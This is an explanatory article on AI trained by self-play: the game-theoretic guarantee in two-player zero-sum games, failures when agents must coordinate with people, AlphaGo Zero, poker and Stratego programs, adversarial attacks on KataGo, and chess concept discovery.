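# AI trained only against itself: surpassing human performance and working with people

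## How self-play works and when it guarantees good play

In self-play, an AI system learns a game, or another task with several participants, by practicing against or alongside copies of itself. It starts out acting more or less at random, learns what leads to good results, and then practices with copies that have learned the same things. Nobody has to show it how to play. The idea goes back at least to the backgammon program TD-Gammon in the 1990s, and it has since produced programs that beat the best people at chess, Go and poker. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, reached that level at Go without training on any human games.

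But some AIs trained by self-play are hard for people to work with. A Go program only has to win, while a self-driving car or a robot in a shared kitchen has to fit in with what people already do, and training without people gives no information about that. How much this matters depends mostly on the kind of game. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other players' decisions, describes this dependence fairly exactly.

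### The training loop

An agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, usually a neural network that gives a probability to each available action. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. In Go, the reward can be just 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no reward for individual moves during the game.

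An agent learning a game needs an opponent to practice against, and in self-play that opponent is the agent's own policy. In each round, the current policy plays a batch of games against itself, the algorithm shifts the network toward the choices that led to better results, and the updated policy plays both sides in the next round. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker*, describe a version of this loop for their poker program Pluribus, which began with completely random play and used no record of earlier games by people or machines. After each simulated hand, the algorithm reviews one player's decisions and calculates how much better or worse each alternative would have done, which is possible because it has access to every player's policy. It then makes the alternatives that would have done better more probable in later hands.

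Training gets harder over time because the opponent improves. An agent that wins or loses every game gets the same reward whatever it tries, so it can't learn from the reward which choices were better. Against an opponent of about equal strength, small differences in play change the result. A copy of the agent is equally strong at every stage of training, so *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) calls self-play a "perfect curriculum". According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), a supervised learning system can only be as good as the fixed set of examples it learns from, while self-play data get better as the agent does. OpenAI's program for one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2 barely won its first game against a semi-professional tester on July 8, 2017, and beat a former world champion 2–0 on August 11.

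*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compares two ways of training the same learning algorithm to play the card game Big 2, either against its own current policy or only against a fixed strategy named Smart. In test games against Smart, the self-trained agent won 32.5% of the time, and the agent trained only against Smart won 29.9%. The gap is small, but most people would expect the agent that trained against Smart to do better.

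An agent that always trains against its latest copy can go in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that favors rock trains its successor to favor paper, which trains the next one to favor scissors, which leads back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but the agent ends up where it began. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a similar problem in larger games, where an agent may lose the ability to beat its own earlier versions. One remedy is fictitious self-play, which trains the agent against an even mixture of all its past policies. In rock-paper-scissors, the mixture moves toward playing each throw a third of the time, which no opponent can beat on average. In the Big 2 experiments, though, agents that trained against saved earlier versions were slightly weaker than agents that trained against the current one.

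### Kinds of game

Whether self-play leads to good play depends on how the players' rewards are related. In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, Go or two-player poker, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward. Most real-life situations are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

The same rules can produce all of these types of game, depending on how the players are rewarded. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, used a negotiation game in which two players divide a handful of books, hats and balls that they value differently, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The game is mixed-motive if each player's reward is the value of the items they receive, common-payoff if both get the sum of the two values, and zero-sum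 if each gets their own value minus the other player's.

A best response is the policy that earns the highest reward against given policies of the other players. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each policy is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing alone. Self-play tends toward a Nash equilibrium because each round of training moves the agent toward a best response to its own copies. If training settles down completely, it has reached an equilibrium, as Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) point out in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*.

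### The guarantee in two-player zero-sum games

In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing policy while the others keep theirs. In general this gives a player little protection, because real opponents may play differently. The protection is much stronger in a two-player zero-sum game, where a player who keeps to an equilibrium policy gets at least the equilibrium payoff on average, whatever the opponent does.

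Suppose policies A and B form an equilibrium in which the first player uses A, the second uses B, and the first earns v on average. The second player cannot gain by switching from B, and because the second player's gains are the first player's losses, no switch can push the first player below v. Policy A therefore earns at least v on average against every opponent, human or machine. In a balanced game, where neither seat has an advantage or the players alternate seats, v is zero, so A does not lose on average to anyone. Game theorists call A a minimax policy because it minimizes the largest average loss an opponent can inflict. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this type has such policies.

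Equilibrium policies from separate training runs also form an equilibrium when paired with each other. Suppose a second run ends at a different equilibrium, A′ and B′, where the first player earns v′. If A plays against B′, A earns at least v and B′ holds it to at most v′, so v is no greater than v′. Pairing A′ with B gives the reverse inequality. The two values must therefore be equal, so A earns exactly that value against B′, and neither side can gain by changing its policy. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) describes such policies as interchangeable and their payoffs as unique. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) states the general result that, in these games, a pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when both are minimax policies. It therefore doesn't matter which equilibrium a self-play run finds, or that a human opponent has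 never seen anything like it.

Even here, an equilibrium policy protects against losing on average but doesn't always win by as much as possible. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy of throwing each option a third of the time only breaks even against someone who always throws rock, while always throwing paper would win every round. Economists have argued about whether to play the equilibrium against a naive opponent since at least 1956, when Daniel Ellsberg wrote about a "reluctant duelist". Brown and Sandholm argue for the equilibrium because exploiting an opponent leaves the exploiter open to a counterattack if the opponent changes strategy, and because people make so many errors in a game as complicated as poker that the equilibrium policy wins anyway.

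A more serious limit is that the guarantee applies to an equilibrium, and a trained network only approximates one. For the family of algorithms behind Pluribus, the proof covers the average of all the policies used during training, and it holds only as the number of rounds grows without bound. OpenAI's Dota 2 program shows that a strong player trained by self-play can still have weaknesses. One of the top professionals called it unbeatable. Players at a public event then played more than 1,000 games against it, trying anything they liked, and found three kinds of trick that worked. One was to lead a crowd of computer-controlled soldiers around the map until the program's tower fell. Self-play had produced few situations like that, so the program had little practice in them.

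Still, self-play has a very good record in two-player zero-sum games, and that record keeps growing. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an agent trained through self-play, without human demonstrations, held the top of the online strategy game's public one-on-one ladder for two months and beat the strongest human players.

### What goes wrong when players must coordinate

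In a zero-sum game, a human mistake helps the agent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small game trees to show how a mistake hurts the agent when the players are partners. In both trees, an AI agent goes left or right, then a person goes left or right. The agent chooses its move assuming the person will reply perfectly.

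In the competitive tree, the person wants the agent's reward to be low. The agent goes right because it would still get 3 if the person made their best reply, left. The person mistakenly goes right instead, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative tree, both want the reward to be high. The agent goes left because the person's best reply would give them both 8. The person mistakenly goes left, and both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree. In both cases the agent wrongly assumed that the person would play perfectly. With an opponent, that assumption is the worst case for the agent, so a mistake can only help it, but with a partner it is the best case, so a mistake can hurt them both.

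Coordination can also fail between players who make no mistakes. Suppose two drivers approach each other and each picks a side of the road. Both score 1 if they both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and 0 otherwise. Both keeping left and both keeping right are equally good equilibria. Each is a convention, meaning one of several workable ways to coordinate, which succeeds only if the others follow it too. Within one self-play run, the copies soon agree. Any slight early lean toward one side makes that side score better, so the lean grows. The side they settle on depends on the random starting point.

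If there are k equally good conventions and nothing in the game favors any of them, each training run settles on a given convention with probability 1/k. Two agents from separate runs therefore both settle on that convention with probability 1/k², and summing over all k conventions gives a 1/k chance that they match. In the road example, that chance is one in two. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe a game with ten identical levers in which two strangers score a point only if they pull the same one, so their chance is one in ten. More training doesn't improve these odds, because it makes each agent follow its own convention more consistently but doesn't affect whether the two agents share one.

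Equilibrium strategies are no longer interchangeable, as they are in the zero-sum case. If one player chooses left from one equilibrium and the other chooses right from the other equilibrium, they crash. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, traces the error to a simplification that many researchers make, which is to treat a common-payoff game as a problem for a single decision-maker who controls every player. This is correct for a central planner. For separate learners, it gives the right value for the best achievable reward but loses the information about which of several optimal combinations each learner will choose.

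Lerer and Peysakhovich observed this problem in experiments that trained groups of ten agents to reach goals in a small simulated road network. Across runs, two incompatible conventions appeared, one for each side of the road, and agents that earned high rewards with their training partners earned less with partners from the other convention. Pairing agents from separate runs, known as cross-play, is the standard check for this problem because it doesn't affect an agent's score with its own copies. In Hu and colleagues' lever game, self-trained agents scored a perfect 1.0 in training but failed entirely to coordinate with agents from other runs.

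People are like agents from another training run in that they have their own conventions, which self-play has no particular reason to find. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue that once a game involves cooperation with people, self-play alone does not guarantee good play, even with infinite computing power and memory. In their clearest example, two agents that start from nothing and have a channel for free messages may well develop a useful code, but it will almost certainly not be English.

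Self-play can still help where theory doesn't guarantee that it will. Liao and colleagues ran up to ten rounds of self-play on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, in their negotiation game. Its average score with human partners rose from 4.6 to 11.6, out of a possible 19, in the common-payoff version and from 0.8 to 4.9 in the mixed-motive version. In the zero-sum version, the only kind of game with a theoretical guarantee, the model did not improve against an outside opponent. This is nearly the reverse of what one would expect, but the model's starting point explains much of it. GPT-3.5 had learned English from human text before self-play began, so it already had the most important convention. It also had basic skills left to learn, since at the outset it reached a valid agreement with itself in only 6.8% of games. Much of the gain came from learning to follow the rules and close a deal,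 and self-play did not appear to teach it negotiating tactics.

### Why a third player removes the guarantee

The guarantee no longer holds with a third player, even if all the rewards still add up to zero. The proof depends on the agent gaining whatever its opponent loses. With three players, one opponent's blunder may help the other opponent and leave the agent worse off.

Self-play's guarantee for two-player zero-sum games does not extend to zero-sum games with three players. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) points out that any two-player game, cooperative or not, becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a dummy player who makes no decisions and whose reward is minus the sum of the other two players' rewards. In the road game, the dummy receives −2 whenever the drivers match. The rewards then sum to zero, but the drivers still have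 the same coordination problem.

Brown and Sandholm give the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player independently computes an equilibrium and takes their spot in it, the stands will almost never be evenly spaced.

Pluribus, which learned mainly through self-play from scratch, beat elite professionals at six-player poker. Brown and Sandholm aimed for a program that consistently beats people, and they tested whether they had one. They did not claim to have found an equilibrium, or that one would be worth playing. Bakhtin and colleagues class six-player poker as a "highly adversarial" game. That seems to explain the result, because poker players have little use for partners and so there are few conventions to get wrong.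 Seven-player Diplomacy differs in that nobody can win the board game without allies.

### Four ways to bring people in

Where self-play does not guarantee good play, training has to include information about people. This information can enter in four main ways. The differences matter because a system that uses no human data in one sense may rely heavily on people in another.

The most direct approach is to use examples of human behavior. Behavior cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation. It captures conventions well but skill less well. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reviews evidence from chess and Go that policies cloned from expert games play clearly worse than the experts. But a few examples can be enough to establish a convention, even when they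 are far too few to teach the game. Lerer and Peysakhovich added a small sample of the existing drivers' actions to self-play in their road network. The agents then learned to drive on the locally correct side and earned almost as much reward as if they had trained with that group from the start. Cloning the same sample without self-play did not work.

People can also judge a system's output without doing the task themselves. Their feedback, such as a choice between two answers to the same question, becomes part of the reward. This method suits tasks where people can recognize good work more easily than they can produce or define it.

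A hand-written reward is a third route for human knowledge. OpenAI's Dota 2 program learned from no human games, but its reward counted more than victory. It included basic measures that somebody who knew Dota had judged important, such as the character's health and its "last hits", the killing blows on enemy units. The developers also chose a few dozen sets of equipment that the program could buy, and added one more after a professional beat the program with it. The Generals.io agent of 2026 did not use extra rewards of this type.

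Finally, designers can build a preference for sensible conventions into the training method, without using any data about people. If one of the ten levers in Hu and colleagues' lever game gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 1, ordinary self-play never settles on it, because any other lever gives more when both copies pull it. Their method, other-play, scrambles the labels of the nine identical levers separately for each copy during training, so the copies cannot agree on "the third from the left". If both pull one of those nine, they match only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. The odd lever gives 0.9 every time, so two agents trained this way in different laboratories would both choose it. This works only where the game has such a distinguishing feature, and nothing in the physics of a road favors driving on the left or the right.

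### Staying close to human play

Cloned policies are human-like and rather weak, and self-trained policies are strong and sometimes alien. A common way to combine them is to train or plan for reward while charging the agent for straying from the human policy. The cloned policy then serves as the anchor policy, and the agent maximizes

expected reward − λ × KL(policy, anchor).

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. To compute it, we take the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the anchor's for each action, then average these logarithms, weighting each by how often the policy takes that action. The result is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The number λ sets how strongly the agent is penalized for moving away from the anchor, so a larger λ keeps it closer to the anchor at the expense of reward.

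For a single decision with known rewards, this problem has an exact solution:

policy(action) ∝ anchor(action) × exp(reward(action) / λ),

where ∝ means that one rescales the numbers so that they add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives it in a few lines. Call the policy in the formula the target. A little algebra shows that the whole objective equals a constant minus λ times the KL divergence between the agent's policy and the target. Since a divergence is never negative, the best the agent can do is to make it zero by playing the target itself. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and researchers in control theory and in language models later arrived at it independently.

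Suppose the anchor gives 90% probability to a familiar human move worth 1.0 and 10% to a new move worth 1.5. At λ = 0.1, the extra 0.5 of reward multiplies the new move's odds by exp(5), about 148. This raises the odds from 1 to 9 to roughly 16 to 1, so the agent plays the new move 94% of the time. At λ = 1, the multiplier is only exp(0.5), about 1.65, and the agent plays the new move 15.5% of the time. The two moves are equally likely when λ is about 0.23. With the same anchor and rewards, the designer's choice of λ therefore determines how far the agent departs from human play.

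When two actions earn the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for both, so the anchor's relative preference between them is unchanged at any λ. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) treat this as a defect in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, because a language model that has several equally good answers goes on favoring the ones it favored before. In the road game it is desirable, because the agent should follow the convention its human partners already use. If the anchor comes from a country where 95% of recorded choices are to keep right, then with a partner who follows the anchor, keeping right earns 0.95 on average and keeping left earns 0.05. At λ = 0.5, the formula has the agent keep right 99% of the time, so it follows the human convention more consistently than the people in the data did.

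In a real game the rewards depend on what the other players do, so an algorithm has to repeat the calculation many times as everyone's policy shifts. Jacob and colleagues proved that with their method for doing this, the policy's distance from the anchor shrinks in inverse proportion to λ. They also proved that in a two-player zero-sum game the policies approach an equilibrium, but only to within an error that grows with λ. An agent that stays close to human play therefore gives up part of the minimax guarantee.

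The penalty most strongly discourages moves that people rarely make. If the anchor assigns the new move in the example a probability of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10, the agent plays it only about 1.5% of the time even at λ = 0.1, although it is worth 50% more than the familiar move. The agent never plays a move to which the anchor assigns zero probability, however much that move is worth.

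## Go, poker and Stratego: surpassing people without learning from them

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so in principle the minimax guarantee applies to it. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat a world champion when it defeated Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Its networks had first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through self-play. DeepMind later left out the human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes the resulting program, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play.

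### How AlphaGo Zero learns

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. Its input is the position of both players' stones now and over the last seven turns, plus whose turn it is. The network outputs a policy, p, and a value, v. The policy gives a probability to each of 362 moves (the 361 points of the board and a pass). The value predicts the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The network starts with random weights, so both outputs are useless at first.

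Before each move, the program uses the network to run a Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates 1,600 lines of play from the current position, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At each position along a line, it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average forecast from the lines that have gone through move a, and P(a) is the probability the network gave that move. N(a) is the number of lines through the move, N is the number of lines through any move from that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. The network gave move A a probability of 60%, and the 80 lines through it have an average forecast of 0.1. It gave move B only 5%, and the 4 lines through it have an average of 0.3. A scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.17, and B scores 0.3 + 0.05 × 10/5, or 0.4, so the search tries B next. The search begins with the moves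 the network rated most probable and shifts toward those with higher average forecasts.

When a line reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it once, and the program includes that forecast in the averages of the moves that led there. After 1,600 lines, the program computes a second set of move probabilities, π, from the share of lines that went through each move. Moves chosen using π are usually much stronger than moves chosen using the network's own probabilities, p. For the first 30 moves of a self-play game, the program picks moves at random in proportion to π so that the games vary. After that, it plays the move with the most lines.

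At the end of the game, every position in it has two training targets: the search's probabilities π and the result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts the network's weights w to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖w‖².

The first term is the error in the forecast. The second is smallest when p equals π, so minimizing it moves the network toward the search's choices. The third keeps the weights small, which helps prevent overfitting. If the network gave a move 5% and the search tried it in 40% of its lines, training raises the 5%. The next search starts from better guesses and can find even better moves.

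The search gives the network a target at every move, so it learns much more easily than it would from wins and losses alone. In *Eric Jang*, an interview with a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, Dwarkesh Patel contrasts this with simple reinforcement learning on language models, where the algorithm has to identify which of 100,000 or more word fragments led to a correct answer.

AlphaGo Zero also has a safeguard against getting worse. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. It replaces that network in generating self-play games only if it wins more than 55% of the 400.

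### Matches against earlier versions

The first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for several months before beating Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the time limits of the Seoul match. It ran on 4 of Google's AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. A second run, with a network twice as deep, took 40 days and 29 million games. That version beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier program, 89–11.

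| Version | Human games in training | Result against people | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | Beat European champion Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | Played only other programs | 5,185 |

On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of the time. Without search, the final AlphaGo Zero network was rated 3,055, and looking ahead added more than 2,000 points.

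The 100–0 score doesn't isolate the effect of human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues trained different designs on the same games, changing the type of network added over 600 points, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. The match against Master is a closer test because Master used the same network design and learning algorithm, although it started from human games and kept some hand-made features that AlphaGo Zero lacked.

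### A network trained on human games

The cleanest test compared two networks of the same design, each trained for three days. One was AlphaGo Zero, and the researchers trained the other to predict the moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. On a separate collection of professional games, the human-trained network's first choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero. But AlphaGo Zero was the better player. It was weaker at first and overtook the human-trained network within 24 hours.

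The self-trained network was also better at predicting who would win the professionals' games. Its mean squared error was 0.177, against 0.207 for the human-trained network; giving both players even odds in every game would score 0.25. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the researchers gave game results only a hundredth of the usual weight when training on human games, to prevent overfitting to those results. Still, it fits the other evidence, since predicting a professional's moves and judging who is ahead are different skills, and self-play directly trains the ability to judge who is ahead.

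AlphaGo Zero had never seen a human game, but it chose the same move as a professional about half the time. The larger network from the 40-day run, which was stronger, matched slightly more of the moves, at 51.3%. During training, AlphaGo Zero found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, but later it chose previously unknown variations more often. Beginners learn early about ladders, which are chases that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

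Self-play beat imitation in this comparison, but the test can't show that human games are useless as a starting point, because the human-trained network learned mostly from amateur games and had no self-play training afterwards. AlphaGo Master also started from human games, and it lost to AlphaGo Zero by far less than AlphaGo Lee did.

### What "no human data" left in

AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, but its designers gave it some knowledge of Go. Silver and colleagues list what somebody would have to replace to apply the program to another game. The program had the legal moves and could use the rules to work out exactly what position would follow any move. Its design also used the facts that the board is a grid and that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. Finally, it had a scoring rule that determines a winner in any final position. The usual human rules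 leave the score undefined if the players stop before settling the boundaries of their territory, so the researchers trained with a stricter rule set called Tromp–Taylor.

The two most important items on this list are a perfect simulator and an unambiguous winner. With them, a computer can play millions of games without needing a person to tell it what happens next or who won. Chess and the Japanese board game shogi also have both, and in 2018 DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered these games and Go with the same general method. Most tasks outside games have neither a perfect simulator nor an unambiguous measure of success. In a commentary on AlphaGo Zero quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh wrote that reinforcement learning can do much better than methods that rely on human expertise. In 2017 the evidence for this was strongest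 for games where both players see the whole board.

### Hidden information: poker and Stratego

In Go, a move is as good as the position it leads to. In games with hidden information, its value also depends on what the opponent can infer from it. A bluff works only if the player sometimes makes the same move with a strong hand, so a program can't judge a move without considering what it would have done with other cards. Pluribus handled this well enough to beat elite professionals at six-player poker, where the two-player guarantee doesn't apply.

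Stratego is a two-player board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker. The methods that had worked in poker must track every hand a player might hold, so they can't handle this many arrangements. DeepMind's DeepNash, trained by self-play, placed third among players on the Gravon website in 2022, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). But most strong players had left Gravon by then. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

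Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) introduced Ataraxos, the first clearly superhuman Stratego program, in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Ataraxos learned only from games against itself. During training, a KL penalty keeps its choice of moves close to random play, where Diplomacy and driving researchers would use human play. The penalty weakens over time, and the training steps shrink with it. This prevents strategies from going in circles, as they can in rock-paper-scissors. A separate network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos draws many possible arrangements from this network, plays each candidate move forward from them and shifts its policy toward the moves that did best.

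Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has won more Stratego titles than anyone else. The series ran over three weeks, and Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games and lost 2. It also won all four of its 50-game series against three top players of Barrage, a faster version of Stratego.

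Sokota and colleagues trained their program for less than $8,000, while training DeepNash cost an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million. They asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

The same techniques produced the strongest program for *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two "peasants" cooperate against a "landlord". In the tests, both peasants were copies of the same agent, so the program never had to cooperate with an unfamiliar partner.

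### When random play never finds a strategy

Self-play from scratch also needs some early success to learn from. Go always produces a winner, even between two random players. In a real-time strategy game such as StarCraft II, a player has to gather resources, build an army and find the enemy before it can win, and random actions almost never get that far. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached StarCraft's Grandmaster level in 2019, relied on human games to find good strategies. It first learned to imitate them, then improved by playing in a "league" of agents, including "exploiters" trained specifically to find weaknesses in the others.

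An agent can also get past this obstacle without human games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* reports the same difficulty in a simpler strategy game, where a random player rarely captures the enemy base. The researchers started training with the two bases only 2 to 6 steps apart, so that even clumsy play sometimes won, then gradually increased the distance to the full 17 to 28 steps. Two of them had previously built an agent that imitated expert games and received extra rewards for progress, and it reached the top 25 on the public ladder. The new agent used neither imitation nor extra rewards, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It is unclear whether a similar method would have worked for StarCraft, because StarCraft is a much larger game and moving the bases together would not teach most of it.

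### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, at a time when Go looked like the surest example of self-play surpassing people. KataGo learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. Each attacking program, or adversary, played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

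The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Under Tromp–Taylor rules, a few stray enemy stones can cancel a player's territory unless the player captures them, so KataGo ended games it had rated as wins and then lost them when the score was counted. A simple rule against early passing stopped this completely.

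The researchers then trained a new adversary against the corrected program, and it found a more serious weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures the whole group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo simulated 4,096 lines per move, a setting at which KataGo is well above the best human players. With 10 million lines per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

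The adversary beats KataGo, which beats every professional, but it loses easily to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without any computer help. He won even when the bot started with nine extra stones, an advantage that would almost guarantee a professional a win against anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several other top programs.

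### Defenses, and the position in 2026

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary then almost stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 lines per move, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

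Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defense further, along with two others, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). A new adversary won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network, which had trained much more on ring positions, even when KataGo examined 65,536 lines per move. Another adversary found an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

The researchers then ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary trained against the latest KataGo. The final KataGo was good at stopping the attacks it had trained against. But the last adversary, with about a quarter as much training as KataGo, still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 lines per move. A new adversary with less than 5% of KataGo's training won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 lines per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096, so the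 defense made it harder to win with little training.

The third defense used a vision transformer in place of KataGo's type of network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighboring patches. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly. The new program reached top professional strength but lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary.

People have not caught up with Go programs in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start in each game. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he had studied KataGo for months and still could not say he would win consistently with that advantage. Before the match he called beating AI in an even game "currently impossible", according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

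凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user-uploaded column on a Chinese news site, reports an August 2026 livestream in which Ke Jie, winner of eight major titles, said that people can now trick the best Go programs by pretending to play badly, and win even after giving them nine stones. This is weak evidence alone, since the column describes no test games, but it matches what the researchers' own Go expert did. The ring attack probably still works despite attempts to remove it.

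### Why a superhuman policy can have weak spots

A network trained by self-play learns from the positions that come up in its own games. If d(s) is the share of training positions that look like s, training reduces the sum over all positions of d(s) times the network's error on s. Training therefore does little to correct a large error on s if d(s) is close to zero. The error also has little effect on the program's rating, because ordinary opponents seldom reach such positions. An adversary steers every game toward them, and the program almost always loses.

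Practicing against a copy makes this worse. If the network wrongly rates ring-shaped groups as safe, its copy does too, so it doesn't attack them and neither side loses a game because of the mistake. Tseng and colleagues think this is the likely cause of KataGo's weakness, since changing the type of network did not remove it. This would explain how KataGo can play so far from equilibrium in positions that rarely arise in self-play.

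Searching further ahead helps, but the search uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches. In Ataraxos, for example, the search normally includes a penalty for moving away from the trained policy. When the researchers removed that penalty, Ataraxos's Elo rating against a fixed opponent fell from 2,218 to 1,733, lower than with no search at all, because the search was exploiting quirks in its own network that other opponents don't share. Niemeijer's 20 games are some evidence that Ataraxos has no easily exploited weakness, but KataGo faced a much harder test from the ring adversary, which took more than 2,200 days of GPU time to train.

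Lack of practice can't fully explain why KataGo loses to rings. In each round of the nine-round arms race, 18% of its training games were against an adversary, so it saw plenty of them. It learned to handle those rings, then lost to ones of a slightly different size or with different stones inside. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against once they understand the idea. KataGo seems to have learned a collection of shapes rather than the general rule a person learns.

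Both groups of researchers suggest training against a wider range of opponents, as AlphaStar's league did. But finding those opponents takes a lot of computing power. In the arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them.

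## Chess: learning from self-taught engines and playing alongside them

A program that plays far better than people can still be useful to them if they can learn from it or play on the same side. Chess is a good game for testing both because chess programs, or engines, have beaten the best players since the late 1990s, and online servers store huge numbers of human games. AlphaZero never saw a human game, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in its network.

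### Finding concepts that people lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero has learned and people haven't. They wanted ideas that apply across many positions, whereas players normally consult an engine about one position at a time and get back a move and an evaluation.

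They represent a concept as a vector in the network's activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer computes for a position. AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. If the preferred line carries out some plan, there should be a vector v that fits its positions better:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into the preferred and rejected lines. For a plan that avoids something, the inequality points the other way. Many vectors satisfy these conditions, so the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.

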